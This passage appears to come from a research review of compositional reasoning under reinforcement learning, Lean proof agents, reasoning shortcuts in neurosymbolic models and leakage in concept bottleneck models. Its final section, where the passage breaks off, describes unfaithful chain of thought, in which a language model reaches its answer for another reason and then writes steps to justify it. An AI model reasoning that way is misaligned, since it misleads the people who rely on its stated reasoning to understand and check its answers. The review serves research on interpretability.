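In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion. They use a task in which models predict how functions transform a string of text. For example, reversing "ab" and then doubling each letter gives "bbaa". A model could know both functions without being able to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model that learns to combine functions through reinforcement learning has acquired a new skill.

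*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer that first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols and was then rewarded only for correct final answers. After the reward training, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. This is evidence that repeated sampling is not always enough.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some probability, so almost any solution is technically within reach. But if the model has a 10% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it will produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to find it by sampling. Reinforcement learning could make the solution common if the model can first learn from shorter problems or partly correct solutions.

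*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled what a model knew before reinforcement learning. Its problems use arithmetic with 11 numbers, each represented by an unfamiliar symbol. Some problems require finding the result of several operations on a given starting number, which is easier to do by working forwards. Others require finding the starting number from the result, which is easier to do by working backwards.

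They trained versions of the model on worked solutions that went forwards, backwards or a mixture of the two. These problems had two to five operations. Reinforcement learning then used either similar problems or harder ones with six to nine operations. Accuracy on the harder problems was:

| Worked solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on easy problems | After practice on hard problems |
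|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had learned both methods at first chose between them more or less at random. During reinforcement learning, it quickly learned which method suited which problem, and harder practice made it better at carrying them out. The other two models also improved at the one method each had learned, where there was room for improvement, but neither discovered the other method.

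Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems with several parts, where the answer to one part becomes an input to the next. When the worked solutions included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. They say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

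The starting success rate might explain the difference. Training can reinforce correct combinations of two skills if the model occasionally produces them, but a model that almost never does may not get enough rewards. Nobody has tested this explanation by matching the starting success rates in the two experiments.

Other studies also suggest that practising skills separately isn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at individual maths skills, but the models usually failed on problems that required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks transfers to the individual skills better than the reverse.

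*Composition-RL* (2026) links maths problems by using the answer to one in another. After practice on linked pairs, a four-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of problems with three linked parts, compared with 40.3% after ordinary practice. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. The model gets no reward for the first answer alone, but it normally needs that answer to solve the second part. The people who link the problems therefore know a useful subgoal, though they never label it for the model.

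Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can be combined to reach 45 as (2 + 3) × (4 + 5). Models learned balanced calculations like this one earlier than long, nested ones, and transferred what they had learned to larger sets of numbers and new arrangements. They still had trouble with calculations nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

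### Systems that write their own subproblems

Theorem provers can get feedback on subproblems they invent themselves. Many now combine a language model with Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The model breaks a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and tries to prove each one.

*Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Before it works on the lemmas, it has to prove in Lean that they together imply the original theorem. It can then assign independent lemmas to several agents at once, and each agent can split its lemma further. The system tracks which statements depend on which others and rechecks the finished proofs before combining them.

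Suppose the theorem is that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is divisible by 6 for every positive whole number n. The system could propose one lemma that the product is divisible by 2 and another that it is divisible by 3. Lean can confirm that these are enough before anyone has proved either of them. It would also accept a single lemma that the product is divisible by 12, which implies the theorem but is false, since the product is 6 when n is 1. The check ensures that the lemmas are sufficient to prove the theorem, but they may be false or no easier to prove.

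A system therefore needs a way to recover from bad lemmas. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) presents a system for proving that real-time computer systems meet their deadlines, using Rocq, another proof checker. If an agent can't prove a lemma, it reports why it failed and what information was missing. The main agent then revises the plan but keeps every lemma that already has a proof. For example, if the system has proved lemma A but not lemma B, the main agent can split B into C and D without proving A again.

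Checking each lemma separately avoids much of the difficulty with final rewards. Suppose a theorem needs ten lemmas, and each attempt to prove one has a 50% chance of success. A system that had to prove all ten in one attempt would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. If it can keep each proof that works, it needs only about 20 attempts at individual lemmas on average. This calculation assumes the system already has good lemmas, so it leaves out the work of finding them.

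The language model's prompt can also discourage useless lemmas. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids lemmas that are redundant or merely restate the theorem's assumptions. The prompt also calls for putting as much of the reasoning as possible into the lemmas, so that combining them is trivial.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas doesn't always help, though. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents changed their own code and competed with one another. One agent added a procedure that proposed up to five lemmas, proved them one at a time and combined the results, but other versions eventually displaced it. One reason was that it tried lemmas only after simpler methods had failed, which left the procedure with the hardest theorems. A fair test would give two versions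 of a prover the same theorems and amount of computation, and let only one propose lemmas.

By the end of 2026, provers could propose, check and revise their own subproblems in mathematical research and software verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this approach suits Lean because many Lean proofs are short once the system has found the right intermediate fact. It also lists earlier provers that split theorems into smaller goals, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Hilbert.

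The success of these systems doesn't show that a model can learn to choose good lemmas from final rewards alone. Language models are also trained on many proofs written by people, who use lemmas all the time, and developers often don't disclose how they trained the models. Much of the systems' advantage also comes from the proof checker, which gives precise feedback on each step and has no equivalent for most reasoning outside formal mathematics and software.

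## Can the answer be right while the concepts are wrong?

Reinforcement learning can reward a wrong step that happens to lead to an accepted answer. A network that identifies concepts in pictures can make a similar mistake on every example.

Suppose a system receives two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. A neural network reads the digits, and a fixed rule calculates their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The designers train the system on the XOR alone, and the network learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

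| Images | Readings | XOR of readings | True XOR | AND of readings | True AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network gets every XOR right even though it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the designers then reuse it for AND, which is 1 only when both digits are 1, it fails on 00 and 11, two of the four possible inputs. More XOR examples or longer training wouldn't help, because the training loss is already as low as it can be.

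In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use the term *reasoning shortcut* for a case where a model fits the training answers as well as any model could, but its concepts differ from the true ones. They study neurosymbolic systems, in which a network reads concepts and a logical rule turns them into an answer. One of their examples is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. The car can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time. The mistake becomes dangerous if an ambulance reuses the same network with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency.

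### When final answers can't detect the mistake

Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reads, and β the rule. The network has a reasoning shortcut if α changes at least one combination of concepts and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

In words, the relabelling never changes the answer, so final answers can't reveal it. The condition assumes that each input has only one correct set of concepts and that each set has only one correct answer.

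*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) counts the solutions that always give the right answer when the training data include every combination of digits. For the XOR of two digits, each answer has two combinations, and the network can map each of them to either one. That gives 2² possibilities per answer and 2² × 2² = 16 solutions, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. Some shortcuts swap digits, while others merge combinations, for example by mapping both 01 and 10 to 01. For the parity of three digits, each answer has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions.

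*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), traces the ambiguity to the rule, the training data, the training objective and the form of the model. To see the effect of the rule, consider two binary concepts. The formula 2c₁ + c₂ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so correct answers require correct concepts. OR gives 1 for three of the combinations, so the network can confuse those three and still answer correctly.

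Missing data can create shortcuts even when the rule is good. Suppose a network learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out these misreadings. The first new sum fixes the meaning of 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and then 3 fixes 2. For XOR, however, more examples can't remove the shortcut once all four combinations are present.

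The form of the model determines which relabellings the network can learn. If it receives both images together, it can learn any of the 15 XOR shortcuts, but if the same network processes each image separately, it can learn only the swap of 0 and 1. In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on three-bit parity and on sums of two digits, using every combination, until they had 30 nearly optimal models of each kind. All the parity models had learned shortcuts, as had 83% to 100% of the addition models. None learned shortcuts when the systems had to process each digit separately.

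Reading the images separately works for three-bit parity because swapping 0 and 1 flips three bits, which changes the answer, while two flips cancel out. The 2026 introduction describes a general test by Wang and others, which puts the same concept in every position and checks that different concepts give different answers. Two-bit XOR fails because 00 and 11 give the same answer, while three-bit parity passes because 000 and 111 give different ones. If a task passes and the same network reads every image, a low error rate on answers implies a low error rate on concepts. The data must still cover enough combinations, as the example with two sums shows.

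A designer can check a task for shortcuts before training. A program called countrss estimates how many the task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead treats the rules as constraints and checks whether exactly one reading of the concepts satisfies them. Checking only for swaps between two concepts can miss shortcuts. For example, a network might learn to read hand signs only from who wins at rock, paper, scissors. Swapping rock and paper would reverse some results, but reading rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves every result the same.

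### Answer accuracy beside concept accuracy

Marconato and colleagues measured the accuracy of both answers and concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd, where a system adds two handwritten digits but trains on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight of these pairs contain only even digits and eight contain only odd ones. A network can therefore read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get the sums right. For example, 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both equal 12.

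The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, for two systems that read each digit separately. DeepProbLog reasons with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth. The entropy term, added to the loss, encourages a network to use all the concepts about equally often.

| Addition to training | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: answers | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
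|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Some concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Entropy term and labels | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Without additions, Logic Tensor Networks got nearly every sum right but almost no digits right. Concept labels made no difference by themselves but a large difference when combined with the entropy term. A third system, which uses the rule only as a penalty during training, never scored above 61.5 on concepts, although its answer scores stayed above 99. Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings by answer accuracy, as is usual, which doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

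The gap was smaller on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Shortcuts may not explain all of the low concept scores, because the actions were often wrong too, and so were some of the labels. Even a network trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3.

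### What each remedy can rule out

Labelling some concepts is the most direct remedy. In the XOR example, one image labelled "0" rules out the swap, provided the network classifies other images of 0 the same way. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit for this purpose. The method assumes that the network represents images of the same concept similarly, which is more plausible for digits than for concepts such as obstacles on a road.

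A network that reads the whole input at once may need far more labels, because it can learn the labelled combinations and still confuse the others. In three-bit parity, labelling six of the eight combinations, three for each answer, still leaves 16 solutions. The 21 concepts in the driving data have about two million combinations.

*Reconstruction* requires the network to redraw the input from its concepts and a separate description of style, such as the handwriting. This prevents it from merging different digits, because the merged concept wouldn't specify which digit to draw. For three-bit parity, reconstruction reduces the 65,536 solutions to 4! × 4! = 576, and adding the six labels leaves only the correct one. Reconstruction alone can't rule out a swap, because a network that labels every 0 as a 1 can still learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is "1". Reconstruction is also hard to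 use on real scenes, where the network would have to redraw an entire street.

Training on *several tasks that share concepts* rules out any relabelling that changes an answer in at least one of them. Adding AND to XOR eliminates the swap, but adding a test of whether the digits are equal doesn't, because its answer is always the opposite of XOR's. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a small benchmark with sums and products of digits, its concept score was 0.0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both. Its answers were already perfect with products alone. The difficulty is finding tasks that distinguish the right concepts and collecting answers for them.

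*Models that report uncertainty* can show which concepts are ambiguous, though they don't remove the shortcut. If the images show 1 and 0 and the answer is 1, that answer fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an ideal model would give each reading a probability of 50%. Many systems can't do this because they calculate a separate probability for each digit. If they rated each digit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, they would also give 25% to (0, 0) and 25% to (1, 1). Half of the probability would then be on pairs that give the wrong answer, so these systems have to commit to one reading to get the answer right.

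The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues describes two ways to deal with concepts that may be wrong even when the answer is right. A method called bears trains five to ten networks to read the concepts differently and averages their outputs, so confidence drops only for the concepts on which the networks disagree. NeSyDM uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so its reading of one concept can depend on its reading of another.

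Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, calculate the average from one trained model. They find the relabellings that preserve the answer, apply each to the model's predictions and average the results. For XOR, they average the original predictions with the swapped ones. The answers don't change, and on benchmarks with handwritten digits the model's confidence matched its accuracy better than an ensemble's did. The method treats relabellings as reversible, which isn't true of shortcuts that merge concepts. It is also exact only if the data have the same symmetry as the rule.

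Knowing which concepts are ambiguous also reduces the labeling effort, because people can label those concepts first. According to the introduction, this works better than choosing what to label based on the uncertainty of an ordinary neurosymbolic system, which is often confident about concepts it gets wrong.

### When the model must also learn the rule

All of these systems receive the correct rule. In many reasoning tasks, the learner also has to find the rule, which gives it more ways to reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits restricted to a small range, they counted 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

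Concept names matter less in this setting because people can correct them afterwards. A network may label a 0 as "1" if its rule makes the same swap. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count a solution as correct if its concepts match the true ones apart from their order and names, and its rule accounts for those differences. Merging all the odd digits into one concept is still a mistake, because renaming can't recover the individual digits.

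Their main theorem is that if a task has no shortcuts that give every input one definite reading, then every model that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts and the right rule. The theorem relies on the two assumptions from the earlier condition and on a third about the rule, that a model can't make an answer more probable by spreading its probability over concepts that lead to different answers. It also assumes that training finds the best possible fit to unlimited data.

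The experiments agree with the theorem where its conditions hold. The table compares DeepProbLog, which is given the rule, with a concept bottleneck that learns its own rule without concept labels. In the third task, Clevr, the models sort images of two to four objects into three classes according to a logical formula.

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Rule given | 98 | 99 | – |
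| Sum of two digits | Rule learned | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Is the sum odd? | Rule given | 99 | 43 | – |
| Is the sum odd? | Rule learned | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Clevr | Rule given | 99 | 25 | – |
| Clevr | Rule learned | 99 | 19 | 1 |

Adding two digits has no shortcuts if the same network reads both, and both systems learned the right concepts for this task from answers alone. The other two tasks have many shortcuts, and high scores on answers came with low scores on every other measure.

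Bortolotti and colleagues then trained models on the odd-sum task without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. A model can handle all the remaining pairs by reading odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second reading from the first. On the omitted pairs, this gives −1, which never occurred in training. The concept bottleneck's answer score on those pairs fell from 99 to 1. Labels for all the concepts raised it to 40, supervision on the rule alone didn't help, and both together raised it to 97.

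Reconstruction and the entropy term had helped in some settings with a known rule, but here they improved neither the concepts nor the rules. Contrastive training on altered copies of the images reduced the merging of digits but did not make the concepts correct.

### SATNet and visual Sudoku

SATNet, published in 2019, is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its creators reported that it solved 63.2% of test Sudoku puzzles given as pictures of digits and needed very little supervision. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) found that the training code had been supplying labels for the individual digits.

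The leak came from how the code calculated the loss. SATNet outputs all 81 cells, including those filled in at the start. The loss should have ignored the filled-in cells, but it compared them with the correct digits too. This makes no difference when the input is symbolic, because SATNet copies those cells unchanged. When the input is pictures, the comparison trains the image network to recognise digits.

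Chang and colleagues removed the leak and ran the system from ten random starting points. Accuracy on visual Sudoku was 0%, and the image network never recognised digits better than chance. On symbolic Sudoku, accuracy stayed at 97.6%. Even with the leak, eight of the ten runs on visual Sudoku failed completely. In the other two, the image network learned to recognise digits before SATNet began to solve puzzles.

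Without the leak, SATNet got the training puzzles wrong as well, so its failure isn't a reasoning shortcut. The final answers probably contain enough information to identify the digits. A network that swapped 5 and 6 would also swap them in the cells it has to fill in, and those cells would not match the answer labels. Training failed to use this information, as it does with parity over a hidden set of bits.

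Later systems succeeded without digit labels. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) first trained the image network on unlabelled pictures, and SATNet could then solve the puzzles. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that a different architecture got 93.5% of boards completely correct. A separate digit reader with 99.2% accuracy would read all the given digits correctly in only about 75% of puzzles, so this system seems to use the relations between cells to help read the digits.

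Chang and colleagues also designed a much easier test, in which a network assigns each digit image to one of ten symbols and SATNet learns which symbol stands for which digit. Some versions of SATNet did no better than chance. After changes to the optimiser, the learning rates and the architecture, SATNet reached 99% accuracy.

### How training chooses among equivalent solutions

When several solutions fit the answers equally well, something other than the answers determines which one is learned. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes the solutions that symmetry permits, those the architecture can realise and those optimisation selects. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) examines which solutions optimisation selects in a task simple enough to work out on paper.

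Their network has to return its input unchanged. In the smallest version, it multiplies a number by w₁ and then by w₂, so any pair of weights whose product is 1, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and ½, is a perfect solution. The training answers contain random noise. Stochastic gradient descent quickly found a pair whose product was 1, but the weights kept drifting until both were 1 or both were −1.

The drift occurs because noisy answers keep pushing the weights around, and they push harder at some solutions than at others. For solutions with a product of 1, the average squared size of the gradient is

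4 × (w₁² + 1/w₁²).

This quantity is 17 when the weights are 2 and ½, and 8 when both are 1 or both are −1. Training with finite steps acts roughly like minimising the usual loss plus a small multiple of this quantity, so it favours solutions where the gradient is small.

The noise therefore eliminates most of the equivalent solutions, but not the one with two negative weights. That solution resembles the XOR swap because the intermediate result has the wrong sign and the second step cancels the error. A run's starting weights determine which of the two solutions it reaches.

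In larger networks, where the weights are matrices, the outcome also depends on the kind of noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, training favours layers that only rotate or reflect the data, and any rotation works if the next layer reverses it. If the noise is 16 times stronger in one direction than in another, the first layer stretches the data twice as much in that direction. If each weight matrix is written as a product of two matrices, the network can still represent the same functions, but it learns to pass the input through unchanged instead.

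Training can thus consistently produce one set of intermediate results rather than another, for reasons unrelated to what they mean to people. Arditi and colleagues studied linear networks without named concepts, so their formulas don't predict which shortcut a digit reader would learn.

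## Do predicted properties make a model's reasoning transparent?

A Raven solver that outputs "black square, size 0.7" before it picks a panel looks easier to check than one that outputs only "candidate 5". Calling its reasoning transparent involves three claims, and each needs its own test:

- a person can read the intermediate output;
- the output is accurate;
- the final answer depends on it.

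The network that swapped 0 and 1 in the XOR task produced readable digits that determined its answers, but the digits were wrong. Testing whether an answer depends on an intermediate output requires changing that output and seeing whether the answer changes.

Designs differ most on this last test. Editing a predicted concept can change the answer if the concept is part of a bottleneck, as in Kwiatkowski and Krawiec's solver, but not if the network predicts it only for an auxiliary loss, as WReN does with rule names. Written steps are harder to classify because a language model may use or ignore them.

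### Correcting one concept

Bottlenecks provide the clearest test of transparency, because a person can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. In the knee X-ray system in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the first stage predicts ten clinical features, and the second uses them to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3.

Suppose the second stage used the made-up formula

grade = 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.8 × narrowing,

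and the first stage predicted 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing. The grade would be 2.0. If a radiologist noticed that the supposed bone spurs were a flaw in the image, she could change the 2 to 0, and the grade would drop to 0.8. The first stage wouldn't have to process the X-ray again.

To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the experiment used a program that replaced the predicted features with the recorded ones, one at a time in a fixed order. Correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from just over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

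How much a correction helps depends on how the two stages were trained. Training the second stage on the true concepts, rather than on the first stage's predictions or jointly with the first stage, gave the most accurate grades when all ten features were corrected, but slightly less accurate grades when none were. In a joint model with too little weight on the concept labels, replacing the predictions with the true values slightly increased the error, because the second stage had learned to use predictions that didn't quite match the concepts they were named after.

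Even a well-trained second stage can respond poorly to corrections. Replacing its small network with a linear formula made corrections less effective, although both versions were about equally accurate without corrections. The paper has no explanation for this, and concludes that accuracy on concepts and answers isn't enough to predict how well corrections will work.

Researchers can also train a linear formula, called a probe, to read concepts from an ordinary network's internal values. On a bird identification task, probes got 9% of concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Even an accurate probe wouldn't show that the network's answer depends on the concept, or how to edit the internal values to change that concept alone.

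### How extra information leaks through

A bottleneck forces the answer to depend on the concept scores, but the scores can also encode information other than the concepts, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Leakage is easy to miss because it usually makes the final answers more accurate.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help. A second stage that used only the two predicted probabilities should have been right 50% of the time, but was right 69% of the time.

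The probabilities still differed from image to image. A network might give an image of a 9 a 2% chance of being a 4, because the two digits look alike, but give an image of a 0 only a 0.01% chance. A person would read both as "no", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the digits apart. The first stage had trained only on the concepts, before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage can occur even when the two stages train separately.

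Joint training can make the problem worse, especially when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the answer was whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the concept labels covered only two of the numbers. When those two have the same sign, their labels determine the answer. When they differ, the answer depends on the third number, which is positive half the time. A network that received the true labels had an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case.) The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number.

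Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" removes most of this extra detail, but not always all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image quite well.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a score for how much a concept leaks about the answer:

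leakage = share of uncertainty removed by the predicted concept − share removed by the true concept.

If the true value of "has a red wing" removes 20% of the uncertainty about a bird's species and the predicted score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. Negative values count as zero because they mean the model has learned the concept badly. A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true ones do.

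Parisini and colleagues also compared pairs of models that score the same on ordinary tests. In one pair, both models got 100% of concepts and 100% of answers right on pictures of simple 3D shapes. When the predicted scores were replaced with the true concepts, one model still got every answer right, while the other fell to about 33%. The only difference was that the model that fell had been trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept labels. Concept accuracy counts scores of 0.6 and 0.9 as the same "yes", but the second stage can treat them differently, and changing both to 1 erases the difference.

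Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when some concepts were missing, and in seven of nine when the second stage was too simple for the task.

Neither test is enough alone. An ordinary bottleneck is leaking if correcting its concepts makes its answers worse, but good results after correction don't rule out leakage. A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one design and 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck. The first design scores lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

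### What the bird benchmark measures

Most research on concept bottlenecks uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, usually with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked whether the concepts can explain models' accuracy on CUB.

They trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph, without the photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while reported accuracies for widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. A bottleneck model could exceed 37.5% because each photograph had only one annotator, and annotators made some mistakes, and because a model can detect degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

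The labels are one reason that predicted concepts may not show how a model reasons. Most studies give every photograph of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote, so a bird with its legs hidden still has a label for leg colour. These labels match what the annotator marked in only about 82% of cases. A model with 95% concept accuracy must therefore be getting many concepts right by recognising the species first and then predicting what such birds usually look like. A bottleneck is supposed to guarantee the opposite order, in which the model predicts the concepts first and uses them to identify the species.

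Another part is information missing from the displayed scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers but shows the user only one score for it. The version that Saralajew and colleagues tested identified 76.9% of the birds, while a classifier that received only the displayed scores identified 69.7%. For models trained on the annotations for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

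The scores also depend on the wrong parts of the picture. When each score could use only a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy of a classifier using the scores fell from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. Most of the extra information about species had therefore come from outside the patch. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks may differ in more than how much of the image they cover.

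Blurring the relevant part of the bird is a more direct test. If a score for wing colour depends on the wing, it should drop when the wing is blurred. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random region lowered it by about half as much. Blurring the relevant part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, but a person watching the concept scores would have noticed almost no change.

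Scores based only on small patches responded much more strongly, though often to the wrong patch. When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, the patch that determined the score was near the correct body part for 80% of concepts about the head but only 18% of those about the body. The head is a good clue to the species, so the network used it for other concepts too. When each photograph had its own labels, the patch was near the correct part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts.

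This also undermines corrections. If the score for "curved beak" is a clue to the species, the second stage learns to use it as one. Someone who looks at the beak and corrects the score is changing a number that means something other than whether the beak is curved.

### Can a leaking model still be useful?

Some researchers think the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a bottleneck built to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of species, while a model that added 500 unlabelled numbers to the same concepts identified 73.3%.

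The larger model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalized wrong answers made after all the concepts had been replaced with their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs that counted most for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same as in the model without leakage, about as many as match between two such models trained from different starting weights. Without the penalty, only two of the five matched.

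This is good evidence that the answers depend on the named concepts in much the same way as before. But they also depend on 500 numbers that nobody can interpret, and those numbers account for the gain of 26 percentage points. The concepts explain part of the prediction, which may be enough to correct a mistake but not to justify a decision.

Even corrections can make a model's predictions worse when a person makes only a few of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models on sets of 50 bird concepts, with the same penalty, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Once all 50 were correct, the average loss was slightly lower than at the start. But in 91.2% of the orders, it was higher at some point than with no corrections.

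This is probably because the second stage learns to combine the concept scores, including their usual mistakes, with the unlabelled numbers. Correcting one score leaves the rest unchanged and can create a combination that never occurred in training. Verghese and colleagues added another penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%. The harm was small even without the new penalty, with the loss rising by an average of 0.0054 at its worst point, compared with 0.0004 with the penalty.

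### What does a bottleneck cost in accuracy?

The original experiments in *Concept Bottleneck Models* suggested that a bottleneck reduces accuracy little. On X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, and on birds it scored 80.1% compared with 82.5%. However, correcting the predicted concepts didn't improve the joint bird model. Training the second stage on true concepts made corrections work better, but accuracy without corrections was only 76.0%.

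Newer results depend heavily on the dataset. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, added a penalty for any information about the image that the concepts contain, while still training the concepts to predict the answer. They compared several bottleneck designs with an ordinary network that predicts no concepts:

| Dataset | No concepts | Joint bottleneck | Joint bottleneck with penalty | Best design with penalty |
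|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 91.9% | 70.8% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 89.3% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| aPY (objects) | 86.6% | 79.7% | 86.0% | 87.9% |

The performance drop is close to zero for animals and objects but still 14 points for birds, where 200 similar species are hard to describe with 112 attributes.

The penalty also lowered a measure of leakage on birds, from 4.69 to 2.00 for the joint bottleneck. But Parisini and colleagues had found that this measure gives clearly positive values for models that cannot leak and varies a lot when repeated on one model, which weakens the evidence. The most accurate design for birds scored 6.15 with the penalty, worse than the joint bottleneck without the penalty, so some of that design's accuracy may come from leakage.

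*AnyBottle* (2026) reports that its bottlenecks match or exceed the accuracy of an ordinary network on six datasets, without needing people to label the concepts. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the predictions rely on the concepts themselves. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the safest known protection against leakage, using yes-or-no concepts and training the two stages separately, still lowers accuracy considerably.

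### Do written steps show what determined the answer?

A chain of thought is easier to read than a list of concept scores. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. It can be unfaithful even when every step is correct, because the model may have settled on the answer for another reason and then written the steps to justify it.

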